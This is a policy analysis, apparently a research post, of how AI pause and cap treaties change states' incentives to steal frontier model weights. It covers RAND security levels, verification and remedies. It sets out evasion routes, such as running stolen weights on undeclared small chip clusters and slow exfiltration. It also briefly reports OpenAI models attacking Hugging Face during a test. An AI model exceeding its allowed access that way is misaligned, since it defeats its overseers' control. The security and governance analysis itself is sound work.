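No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The cases that became public in 2026 do not change what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found for the period up to the end of 2025, and the one or two cases that RAND counted were leaks. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, lists the OpenAI forum breach and the Google case among known security failures and treats weight theft as still to come.

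We can conclude little from this lack of public reports. Glitz and Meyersson found that West German authorities exposed very few of the informants engaged in industrial espionage, and the scale of East Germany's programme became known only because one database survived. A state that copied a model and ran it only inside its own intelligence service would leave even less evidence for outsiders to find.

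### Why thieves might leave weights alone

In the known AI cases, thieves repeatedly took know-how or copied outputs, but none took a finished model. We would expect this if weights lose value quickly in a race. A newer model replaces an old one, while new methods add to what thieves already know and each release gives them better outputs to copy.

The cases are too few to support that conclusion, and in two of them the person had little choice about what to take. The intruder at OpenAI got into a discussion forum and took what was there. Ding, an engineer, presumably took the kind of secrets his work gave him access to. Neither is known to have passed up a chance to take weights.

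Weights may also be better guarded, and nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes. This probably explains why lone insiders and small groups have not stolen one. This explanation is less convincing for a determined state, since Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were well short of SL5. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to Chinese espionage in particular, and The Cipher Brief mentions experts who think commercial security products cannot protect internet-connected systems from a state.

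If a state can steal model weights, one may already have done so. Victims can detect distillation because it runs through their own servers, and Ding's theft came to light because Google could find out what its employee had copied. A list of known cases will therefore contain mostly the kinds of theft that victims can detect, regardless of which kinds thieves prefer.

For companies, the best explanation is probably that outputs are easy to copy. A company that wants a competitive product can open an account, ask questions and train its own model on the answers, and Just Security puts the expected penalty for being caught at close to zero. The company can choose a model size that suits its chips, and it can publish the result, which it could hardly do with a stolen file because the owner might recognise it. Distillation requires computing power, as Anthropic points out, but so does running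 a large stolen model.

None of this applies to an unreleased model, since outsiders cannot query it. The Cipher Brief argues that these internal models are the most valuable targets. An intelligence service that wanted one for hacking would have little use for a distilled copy of an older public model and no need to publish anything. None of the known thieves was clearly an intelligence service, which is another reason not to generalise from them.

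A slowdown at the frontier would help show which of these explanations is right. If thieves avoid weights mainly because weights soon become outdated, attempts to steal them should become more common once models stop improving. If good security is the reason, a pause would change little as long as developers kept it up. If companies distil because it is easy, a full freeze would close that route and also stop weights from becoming outdated, and both changes would give a determined follower more reason to steal the weights.

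An undetected theft from before the treaty would matter even if nobody stole anything afterward. Suppose a state seven months behind secretly copied a frontier model three months before a 12-month freeze. The copy would be worth 24.5 lead-months if the race continued, but 72.5, about three times as much, with the freeze. The thief would gain this without doing anything more, and the other signatories would not know that one of them already had the model.

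## What pause and cap proposals say about models that already exist

A treaty that limits training would leave existing models in place, including any copies that thieves had already made. None of the main proposals would take those models out of use. The mildest proposal would keep a company from using its newest model for research for a few weeks, while the strictest would end nearly all frontier training and research for decades.

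### A wait between models

Anthropic proposes the mildest limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with access like an employee's would check that they had done so. The phrase in Amodei's title comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter from AI company employees. The employees asked only for the ability to slow down, so their letter gives a thief no start date or duration to plan around.

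Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models reliably do what people intend.

His November essay proposes rules for an American law. The central one, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, though it could use the model for other things. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a company from training a model, or from using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

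Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh reports that the company has also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach the capabilities that worry Häggström, the waits would total only 84 days.

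Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run would cause a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, but they are much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two.

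If such a delay applied to everyone, a theft would be worth 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as in a race. But an American law would not apply to Chinese developers, so a theft would be worth no more to them than in a race.

The wait does create another opportunity for a thief. For up to 90 days, the developer could not use its new model for research, while a thief with a copy could use it from the first day. If the model made research 50 percent faster, the thief would make 4.5 months of progress during a 90-day wait and the developer would make three. This assumes that both would otherwise work at the same speed, but a thief with fewer chips would be slower. The opportunity would return with each new model.

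Amodei also wants rules on security. In a policy essay in June, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". That strategic value would also give a state a reason to steal one. According to a summary on besthub.dev, the framework that Anthropic released that month would require large developers to protect their weights, test their defences regularly and report major security incidents. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Under the November essay's proposal, the risk assessments that companies carry out before training a frontier model or starting to use it internally would also cover security.

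The November essay also proposes making companies disclose serious incidents attributed to a model. This may not cover theft of the model, so the June rule on security incidents matters more here. OpenAI's 2023 forum breach stayed secret for about 15 months. If companies had to report a theft quickly, other countries could react while the copy was still new. American companies would owe all of these duties to their own government. The duties would make theft harder, but they would not settle what happens between two countries when one steals from the other.

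### Export controls and China's response

Amodei's plan for China is for the United States to seek international coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres in other countries. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting the measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. His November essay backs three bills on chips, which Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

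Each of these measures would remove a way for Chinese developers to catch up without stealing weights. A wider American lead makes a stolen model more valuable even if nobody pauses, so the export controls in Amodei's plan would probably raise the payoff of theft more than his waiting period would. But the controls would also make a large model harder to run.

China's commerce ministry seems to have been responding to American accusations of distillation, not to Amodei's essay, when it spoke of "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan reported that the ministry was describing the essay. But on 9 September, three days before Amodei published, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried very similar remarks, which were a reply to the distillation accusations. In the same statement the ministry said that the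 two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, and that China was willing to take part on equal terms.

The state-run *Global Times* and the experts it interviewed criticized the essay itself. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while calling for limits on China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said portraying AI as decisive for national security raises an AI company's political importance and valuation.

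*Global Times* has its own reasons for printing this, but Xiang's objection is serious. The risk of losing an agreement would do little to deter a government that sees the agreement as a way to keep its country behind. Amodei is asking China to cooperate with a plan that gives it more reason to steal model weights.

In a June statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that a real pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had. A stolen model would also keep its value longest under those conditions. Lifland and the AI Futures Project want to move toward such a pause. They think that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead,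 and therefore a deal with China.

### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, so lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Developers would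 stay above a first agreed value until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier or a government that would enforce this.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Each company tests on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. Kaplan also argued that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o, and a limit on loss would have allowed all of that progress.

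A ceiling of this kind helps a thief much less than a freeze does, because a follower may legally train up to it. If the follower keeps improving at race speed, a theft is worth no more than in a race, however long the ceiling holds. Kaplan's objection counts against the ceiling as a safety measure, but it also means that models would keep improving after pretraining, so a stolen copy would go out of date.

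The exception is a follower with too few chips to train a model up to the ceiling at the usual speed, as Moonshot might be without its overseas computing power. Theft would therefore be more valuable under a ceiling combined with export controls than under a ceiling alone.

### A cap that rises in steps

Finke considers a limit on training computation that NATO members and China sign but some weaker countries do not. Finke points out that this, like any compute cap, would not pause AI, even if the limit were lower than the amount developers commonly use. The paper's main question is how such a limit should end.

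Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end a limit on AI training. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most cover only withdrawal by a single state. Finke recommends that the limit hold for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing it. Governments would then raise the limit in steps.

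Each step in relaxing the cap would shorten the useful life of a stolen model. In the earlier example of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and a cap of 10^24, legal models would take about 4.2 years to match the stolen one, or 2.1 years if governments raised the cap tenfold after two years. Finke warns that someone may work to keep the agreement in place after safe development has become possible. A state that relied on a stolen model would have a motive to do this, and the other signatories might not know why it kept voting against relaxation.

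Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal comes from a scenario about chips. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so four months' notice would let the signatories resume training before the outsider caught up. This notice period is fairly short by the standards of international law, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

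The reasoning behind that number doesn't hold for theft. An outsider that steals a signatory's model catches up on the day of the theft, without any construction that satellites could photograph. The signatories would still have to wait four months after they found out, if they did, before they could leave the agreement. A shorter notice period would help them respond, but it would also let a signatory that had just stolen a model leave sooner.

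Finke allows for a state to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can also leave a treaty after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the member states. Stealing a model's weights could give a country that chance if it had the chips to develop the model further. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state that leaves to disclose the events behind its decision, and a treaty on AI might do the same. In that case, a government that had learned of the theft from its spies would have to choose between protecting them and justifying its withdrawal.

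### A freeze that could last decades

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop more AI development, for longer, than any of these proposals. Governments would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft would also restrict research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

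The draft has no end date. MIRI suggests governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had built up a record over years of solving the relevant problems, but expects this may take decades. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but still not be enough. If a five-year freeze kept followers from advancing, a theft on the first day would be worth about 18 times as much as in a race.

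Existing models would stay in use. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so MIRI thinks governments could not stop people from running them but could stop people from changing them much. The draft limits any further training of an older model to 10^23 FLOP, which narrows the post-training loophole described earlier.

That limit would be hard to enforce against a thief. Under the draft, owners must put groups of more than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), or their equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Smaller groups, which cost up to about $500,000 in 2025, can stay outside. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week, so they would need about 73 days to reach 10^23. Their combined memory is 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.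 An intelligence service could therefore run a stolen model of that size, for a few users at a time, on chips it did not have to declare. Splitting a larger group of chips among several sites to stay under the 16-chip limit would break the rules, but MIRI admits that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

A thief could also run the model in a declared data centre, where inspectors would mainly be looking for training. One method MIRI suggests is slowing the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them, which would not stop a thief from running a stolen model.

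MIRI's draft calls for governments to stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model, because after that they would have to control inference as well. In 2025, MIRI thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much. That view is less convincing now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A freeze that started today would preserve stronger models than the draft had in mind, and a thief could use one for the research that the treaty bans.

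MIRI says its plan "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification". To reduce this risk, the draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility, lets governments keep foreign inspectors further away from sensitive sites, and requires the treaty's technical body to maintain "robust security practices".

The draft would also create new ways to steal weights. Developers would have to give the technical body copies of monitored models on request, including the finished weights. These models would be weaker than the old frontier models at first, but they would be the newest available, and the body would gradually build up a collection worth stealing. Auditors supplied by the United States and China would work inside some former AI companies. The draft also lets states use cyber operations to check on each other. A spy who broke into a data centre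 to look for secret training would be well placed to copy the weights, and the owner could not easily tell which the spy intended.

The draft does not treat theft as a separate offence. Its definition of dangerous AI activities refers to the articles on training, chips and research, none of which forbids copying another party's existing model. By contrast, the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Members would respond to such training with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. A state caught with a stolen model could argue that it had trained nothing and was running an existing model, which the treaty allows.

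Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips, and MIRI suggests that members could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. This would make a stolen model harder to run but leave theft as one of the few ways to get a frontier model. East Germany was in a similar position under the Western embargo, and it spied more as the embargo tightened.

### From short delay to long freeze

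The theft argument applies most strongly to MIRI's draft treaty, which lasts longest, holds back followers as well as the leader, and has the strictest limits on the research that would otherwise make a stolen model obsolete. These features also make it the most complete halt, so MIRI could not weaken them without giving up much of what the treaty is for.

Finke's cap comes next, though its effect depends on how low governments set it and how soon they raise it. A low cap that stayed in place for four years would raise the payoff of theft almost as much as a freeze, while a cap close to the size of current training runs would raise it much less. OpenAI's ceiling could last as long, but it would add little to the payoff if followers had enough chips to reach it. Amodei's wait would add the least by itself, and the export controls that go with it would add more.

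| Proposal | What stops | How long | Existing models | Theft of weights | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait between models | Using a new model to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days per model in the proposed law, 14 days at Anthropic now | Stay in use | Companies must protect weights and report security incidents | The government can block models, and fines depend on revenue |
| Ceiling on capability | Passing an agreed score | Until developers show adequate safeguards | Stay in use, and can improve after pretraining | The limit covers what companies train, so a stolen copy does not break it | No outside verifier or enforcer |
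| Cap that rises in steps | Training above a computation limit | A fixed period, then gradual increases | Stay in use | Could justify withdrawal if it changed the balance between countries | Mainly damage to reputation |
| Freeze that could last decades | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that advances general AI | No end date | Stay in use, with limited further training | Not among the activities it defines as dangerous | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |

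## Treaty designs that would reduce the reward for theft

Theft is worthwhile when p × v × G > C + q × P, and a treaty can change every term. Tighter security lowers the chance of success (p) and raises the cost of the operation (C). A month's lead is worth less to the thief (v) if inspectors monitor the chips that could run a stolen model, or if developers stop before they build anything very dangerous. Limits that rise on a schedule, or access to the frozen models, reduce the total lead the thief gains (G). Attribution raises the chance of exposure (q), and penalties increase the damage exposure does to the thief (P). All six remedies have drawbacks, and some of them work against each other.

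### Securing the weights before the freeze

RAND's five security levels correspond to five groups of attackers, ranked by skill and resources. Each level describes the protection that would probably stop its group and every weaker one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor authentication, standard commercial security products |
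| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
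| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The leading developers seem to be near SL3. Two people familiar with recent security reviews told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Mehta (2026) puts both below it (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). On either account, a skilled government team could probably break into their systems.

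Estimates of developers' security have hardly changed in nearly three years. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Thiergart gave the same range in 2025. These are rough judgements and each level is broad, so developers may have improved without reaching the next one. But the models they guard have become far more valuable.

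Reaching SL5 could take about five years, according to Ladish, who attributed the estimate to RAND's work but said he didn't know enough to judge it and hoped it was wrong. He guessed that SL5 might cost a developer a third of its budget. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that some of the measures might take years, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Work has since started. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres, but data centres that meet them still have to be built.

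Suppose a theft has a 20 percent chance of success in a race. A 12-month freeze multiplies the gain by 4.4 for a thief seven months behind, so security would have to cut the chance of success to about 4.5 percent to leave the incentive unchanged. Longer agreements would require security to cut it much further.

| Agreement | Gain compared with a race | Chance of success that leaves the incentive unchanged |
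|---|---|---|
| 3-month delay | 1.9 times | 10.8% |
| Lasting cap at 0.3 of race speed | 3.3 times | 6.0% |
| 12-month freeze | 4.4 times | 4.5% |
| 36-month freeze | 11.3 times | 1.8% |
| 5-year freeze | 18 times | 1.1% |

Nobody knows the real starting figure, and the security levels don't provide one. RAND defines SL5 as a system that could plausibly stop "most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. A system that stopped 70 percent of them would fit that definition but let 30 percent succeed, far from 4.5 percent. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about the top levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

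Raising the cost of theft probably does less than reducing the reward. RAND points out that states maintain hacking tools and teams that they reuse, so one more operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Security raises a state's costs mainly when it forces the state to do something new, such as recruiting an insider.

### Whether time favours the defender

A pause should make model weights easier to defend, because developers would have a fixed set of files to protect, fewer engineers would need to handle them, and companies would not be rushing out a new model every few months. Developers could also move their strongest unreleased models to storage with no network connection, which few would accept during a race.

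A pause also gives a thief more time, which can defeat a defence that works well in a race. If SL4 hardware limits outbound data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about seven and a half months. In a race, a thief seven months behind would have trained an equal model by then, so the copy would be worthless. In a 36-month freeze, the thief would still have 28 months to use it, and would gain 223 lead-months. The limit would have to be about 18 kilobytes a second to make the copy worthless again. That is about 4,400 tokens a second at four bytes each, which might be enough for a research site but not for a popular public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work at all and how much they would burden legitimate users.

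Security that improves during the freeze may also come too late, because the reward for theft is greatest at the start. Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 20 percent on the first day of a 36-month freeze and falls to 2 percent after a year of security work. An attempt on the first day has an expected gain of 55 lead-months, compared with about 5 in a race. An attempt a year later has an expected gain of less than 4.

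The better protection has to be in place before the treaty starts, by about the length of the thief's lag, because a copy stolen any later would still be ahead of the thief's own models on the first day. Negotiators worried about a Chinese developer would therefore want the new security running about seven months before the start date, and earlier still if they are worried about countries further behind.

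Waiting for SL5 would mean perhaps five more years of racing, which defeats the purpose of the pause. A treaty could more realistically require developers to reach whatever level of security they can within a year, take their strongest models offline on the first day, and continue the longer security work during the freeze. It would have to rely on the other remedies to cover the remaining security gap.

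Companies have been slow to pay for security themselves. Ladish argues that a developer that spent a third of its budget on security would fall behind rivals that did not. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that from 1 January 2027 an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility. A pause would weaken the commercial objection to security spending, because no rival could use the time to train a better model.

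The most serious objection is that trying to secure weights against a superpower would fail and do damage along the way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such security implausible. It says that at most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, that removing them would drive talent abroad, and that the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. The paper instead favors protecting weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and letting the superpowers compete in other areas, such as making chips.

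The part of this objection about losing the race matters less when nobody is racing. But the researchers would still leave, and some might go to countries outside the treaty. If the security is going to fail against China anyway, the United States would lose them for nothing.

### What tight security costs safety research

Governments would agree to a pause mainly to give safety researchers time, and tight security would use up some of that time. Much current safety work consists of trying out ways of training the strongest available models, looking for flaws in the systems that monitor them, and studying what happens inside them. Many people need access to the models for this work, and strict security would limit that access. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments or installing tools, and would see less of one another's work. Research on models' inner workings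 might suffer most, because it can involve exporting so much data that guards couldn't easily rule out theft.

Suppose security measures slowed safety research by a third. A 36-month pause would then produce only 24 months' worth of research at the old pace. If governments extended the pause to 54 months to make up for this, the gain from a theft on the first day would rise from 276.5 to 402.5 lead-months. The security measures would have to cut the chance of theft by almost a third to offset this increase.

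Better tools could reduce the loss. RAND's experts disagreed about whether weights can be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, but RAND thinks well-designed interfaces would ease the problem by letting researchers run experiments without access to the file. Researchers could also do the work that needs wide access on open-weight models, which nobody has to guard. Those models are several months behind the frontier, though, and some of the behaviour that worries people may appear only in the strongest models.

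A treaty should probably not try to keep training methods secret as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these methods, which are harder to protect than weights. The top two levels would require isolated workplaces and limits on researchers' travel and communication. During a freeze, these measures would keep safety researchers apart when they most needed to share results, and a thief could make little lawful use of the methods anyway.

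### Keeping weights where inspectors can watch them

A month's lead from stealing a model is worth less if the thief can run the model only on a few hidden chips. A treaty could therefore require developers to keep frontier weights in a few inspected data centres, and anyone operating a large group of chips to run only models that inspectors know about.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why the two requirements belong together. Many agreements would require monitoring every running copy of a model, which is possible only if someone knows where every copy is. They think one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. Once a copy gets out, inspectors may have lost their only chance to monitor all use of the model. Scher and Thiergart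 therefore list weight security among the measures governments must start developing early. They also suggest that, even without a treaty, very strong security and export controls might let the United States govern frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while.

Inspectors could not undo a theft by ordering the thief to delete the weights. *The Closing Window* explains that nobody can verify deletion, so even a state that had deleted every copy could not prove it. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, along with checkpoints (versions saved during training). Even with tamper-proof training records, somebody might recover the weights from physical signals the hardware emits, and a developer could do this to its own model more easily than an outsider could.

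After a theft, governments would therefore have to watch the thief's chips for as long as the stolen model mattered. *The Closing Window* suggests that inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Checking for approved models is the better defence against theft, because a stolen model doing forbidden work may look much like a legal one doing ordinary work.

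The tools for verifying such a treaty are immature. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Software can already identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to evade detection. It would also miss a thief who only runs a stolen model. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Scher and Thiergart hope that a secure processor attached to existing chips could be ready sooner. It could compare a chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, and they think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

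Companies are also trying to make stolen weights unusable on unapproved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard for doing this from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

Even good monitoring would do little to stop small users, such as a hacking unit, because a few undeclared chips are enough to run a stolen model. It would do more to hinder a state that wanted to run thousands of automated researchers or use the model across its whole economy.

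### Inspecting without exposing the weights

Inspections to verify a pause could give inspectors a chance to steal model weights. *The Closing Window* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep mistrust. That precedent is weaker for AI because an inspector can't walk out with a missile but might walk out with a model. But if the owner keeps foreign inspectors out to protect the weights, the other side can't tell whether the owner is training in secret.

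Some checks need little or no access to secrets. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, and confirm that the cables leaving a group of chips are too slow for training. They could also confirm that the cables are too slow for anyone to copy the weights quickly, which would address both the owner's concern about theft and the rival's concern about training. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let rivals confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal almost nothing, but the state would lose all the benefits of using the models.

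Checking which model a chip is running is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in secure areas of the chip that run only code both sides have approved and reveal nothing else, though they doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state. They also suggest that inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work in data centres both sides trust. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system inspect the site and report only whether it complies. Both sides would have to trust the AI and trust that neither had tampered with it.

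Perfect secrecy and perfect inspection are probably out of reach. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should instead show evidence of tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible to break. This standard is sensible for catching a secret training run, because a state that breaks a seal still has months of training ahead, which gives other states time to react. It works less well against theft, which may be over before anyone checks the seal.

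### Stopping before the most dangerous models exist

The simplest way to reduce the reward for theft is not to build models worth stealing. *The Closing Window* and MIRI's draft both argue that never training a dangerous model would cost far less than containing one. On this view, a treaty that starts early needs to rely less on the measures described above.

A freeze that starts earlier but ends on the same date lasts longer, which increases the gain from theft. Starting a 36-month freeze a year sooner makes it 48 months long and raises the gain by 30 percent, from 276.5 lead-months to 360.5. The earlier start still reduces the reward if a month's lead with next year's model is worth at least 30 percent more than a month's lead with this year's. That requires the value of a lead to double in 31 months or less, which seems likely at the current pace of progress.

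Pausing early means giving up everything the untrained models would have done, including legitimate research and medicine. Political support is also harder to find before the danger is obvious. *The Closing Window* admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and recommends acting early for that reason. Governments asked to give up real benefits may instead see the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

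A freeze may also be late already. The paper counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and assumes that no existing model qualifies. METR's findings at Anthropic make that doubtful for some unreleased models. If those models qualify, a freeze that began now would have to protect them and monitor their use from the first day, and it would only keep the problem from getting worse.

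### Raising the limits on a schedule

A treaty can also erode the advantage of a stolen model by letting everyone improve a little. Suppose governments freeze the frontier for a year, then allow 3.5 months' worth of progress, and allow the same again a year later. If the thief starts seven months behind, the stolen copy is seven months ahead of the thief's own models for the first year, 3.5 months ahead for the second, and no better than them after that. The theft is worth 126 lead-months, which is less than half of the 276.5 it would be worth in a 36-month freeze but still five times its value in a race.

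Raising the training limit reduces the reward for theft only if followers have enough chips to train up to each new limit. If only the leader does, it pulls away, and a stolen copy of its model stays just as far ahead of the thief's own models. Governments that want to reduce that reward would have to let followers advance, which many American supporters of a pause would dislike.

A treaty that lets AI capabilities rise on a schedule may have to lower its compute cap over time. Progress at a quarter of race speed would be roughly a twofold improvement a year. Better methods alone would provide about threefold, so governments would have to cut the cap by about a third each year to keep to that pace. *The Closing Window* reports estimates of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 60-fold, and at the higher rates the cap would have to fall much faster. Existing law shows how easily a threshold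 can be left unchanged. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and Ansari notes that the act allows for updates but contains no formula for making them.

The main objection to raising the limits on a schedule is that the pause is meant to prevent progress. Each increase that makes a stolen model more outdated also brings dangerous models closer. A government that thinks safety research needs ten years would give up some safety to discourage theft, and it might do better to put the same political effort into security. A schedule makes most sense for a treaty whose members expected to raise the limits anyway. They could do so in small, frequent steps that depend on safety results, so that a thief could not count on the limits staying fixed for any particular period.

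### Making theft a violation

Naming theft as a violation, which MIRI's draft treaty does not do, would be easy and would raise the expected penalty, q × P, but the penalty must be large to matter. If a state considers a theft with a 20 percent chance of success just worthwhile in a race, the cost plus the expected penalty must rise from about 5 to 22 times the value of a lead-month to keep the theft from becoming more attractive in a 12-month freeze. If the operation costs little and the victim has a one-in-four chance of tracing it, the penalty must be worth about 87 lead-months, not far below the 108.5 that the thief would gain. For a 36-month freeze, it must be worth about 221.

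Sanctions on a few companies would not come close to offsetting the gain from stealing weights, but losing the treaty might, for a state that valued it. Doubling the chance of tracing a theft raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the penalty itself. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Security Priorities* that the US government usually works out who is behind a major hacking operation but finds it harder to prove it in public. Without public proof, the thief can deny the theft, and the other treaty members have an excuse not to respond.

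A treaty could avoid part of this problem by banning the use of a stolen model as well as the break-in. Each member would register its frontier models with the inspectors, in a form that identifies the weights without revealing them. A member found running an unregistered model much more capable than any it had declared would have to explain where the model came from. Inspectors would no longer need to identify the hacker, but they would still have to find the model, and a state could run it on chips they never see.

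The treaty would also have to distinguish theft from ordinary spying, since states will spy on each other to check compliance and MIRI's draft allows it. A workable rule might tolerate spying on a rival's systems but ban copying the weights. Governments would sometimes break the rule, and accused states would deny having copied anything.

Gekker and colleagues recommend that the United States announce its own policy on the theft of weights, with or without a treaty. The policy would include a detailed, mostly classified response plan and a short public statement meant to deter foreign governments. After consulting more than 20 specialists, they put this among the ten most important priorities in AI security. They also warn that a government that names certain AI systems as strategic assets tells its rivals which ones are worth stealing, and may suggest that it is worried about protecting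 them.

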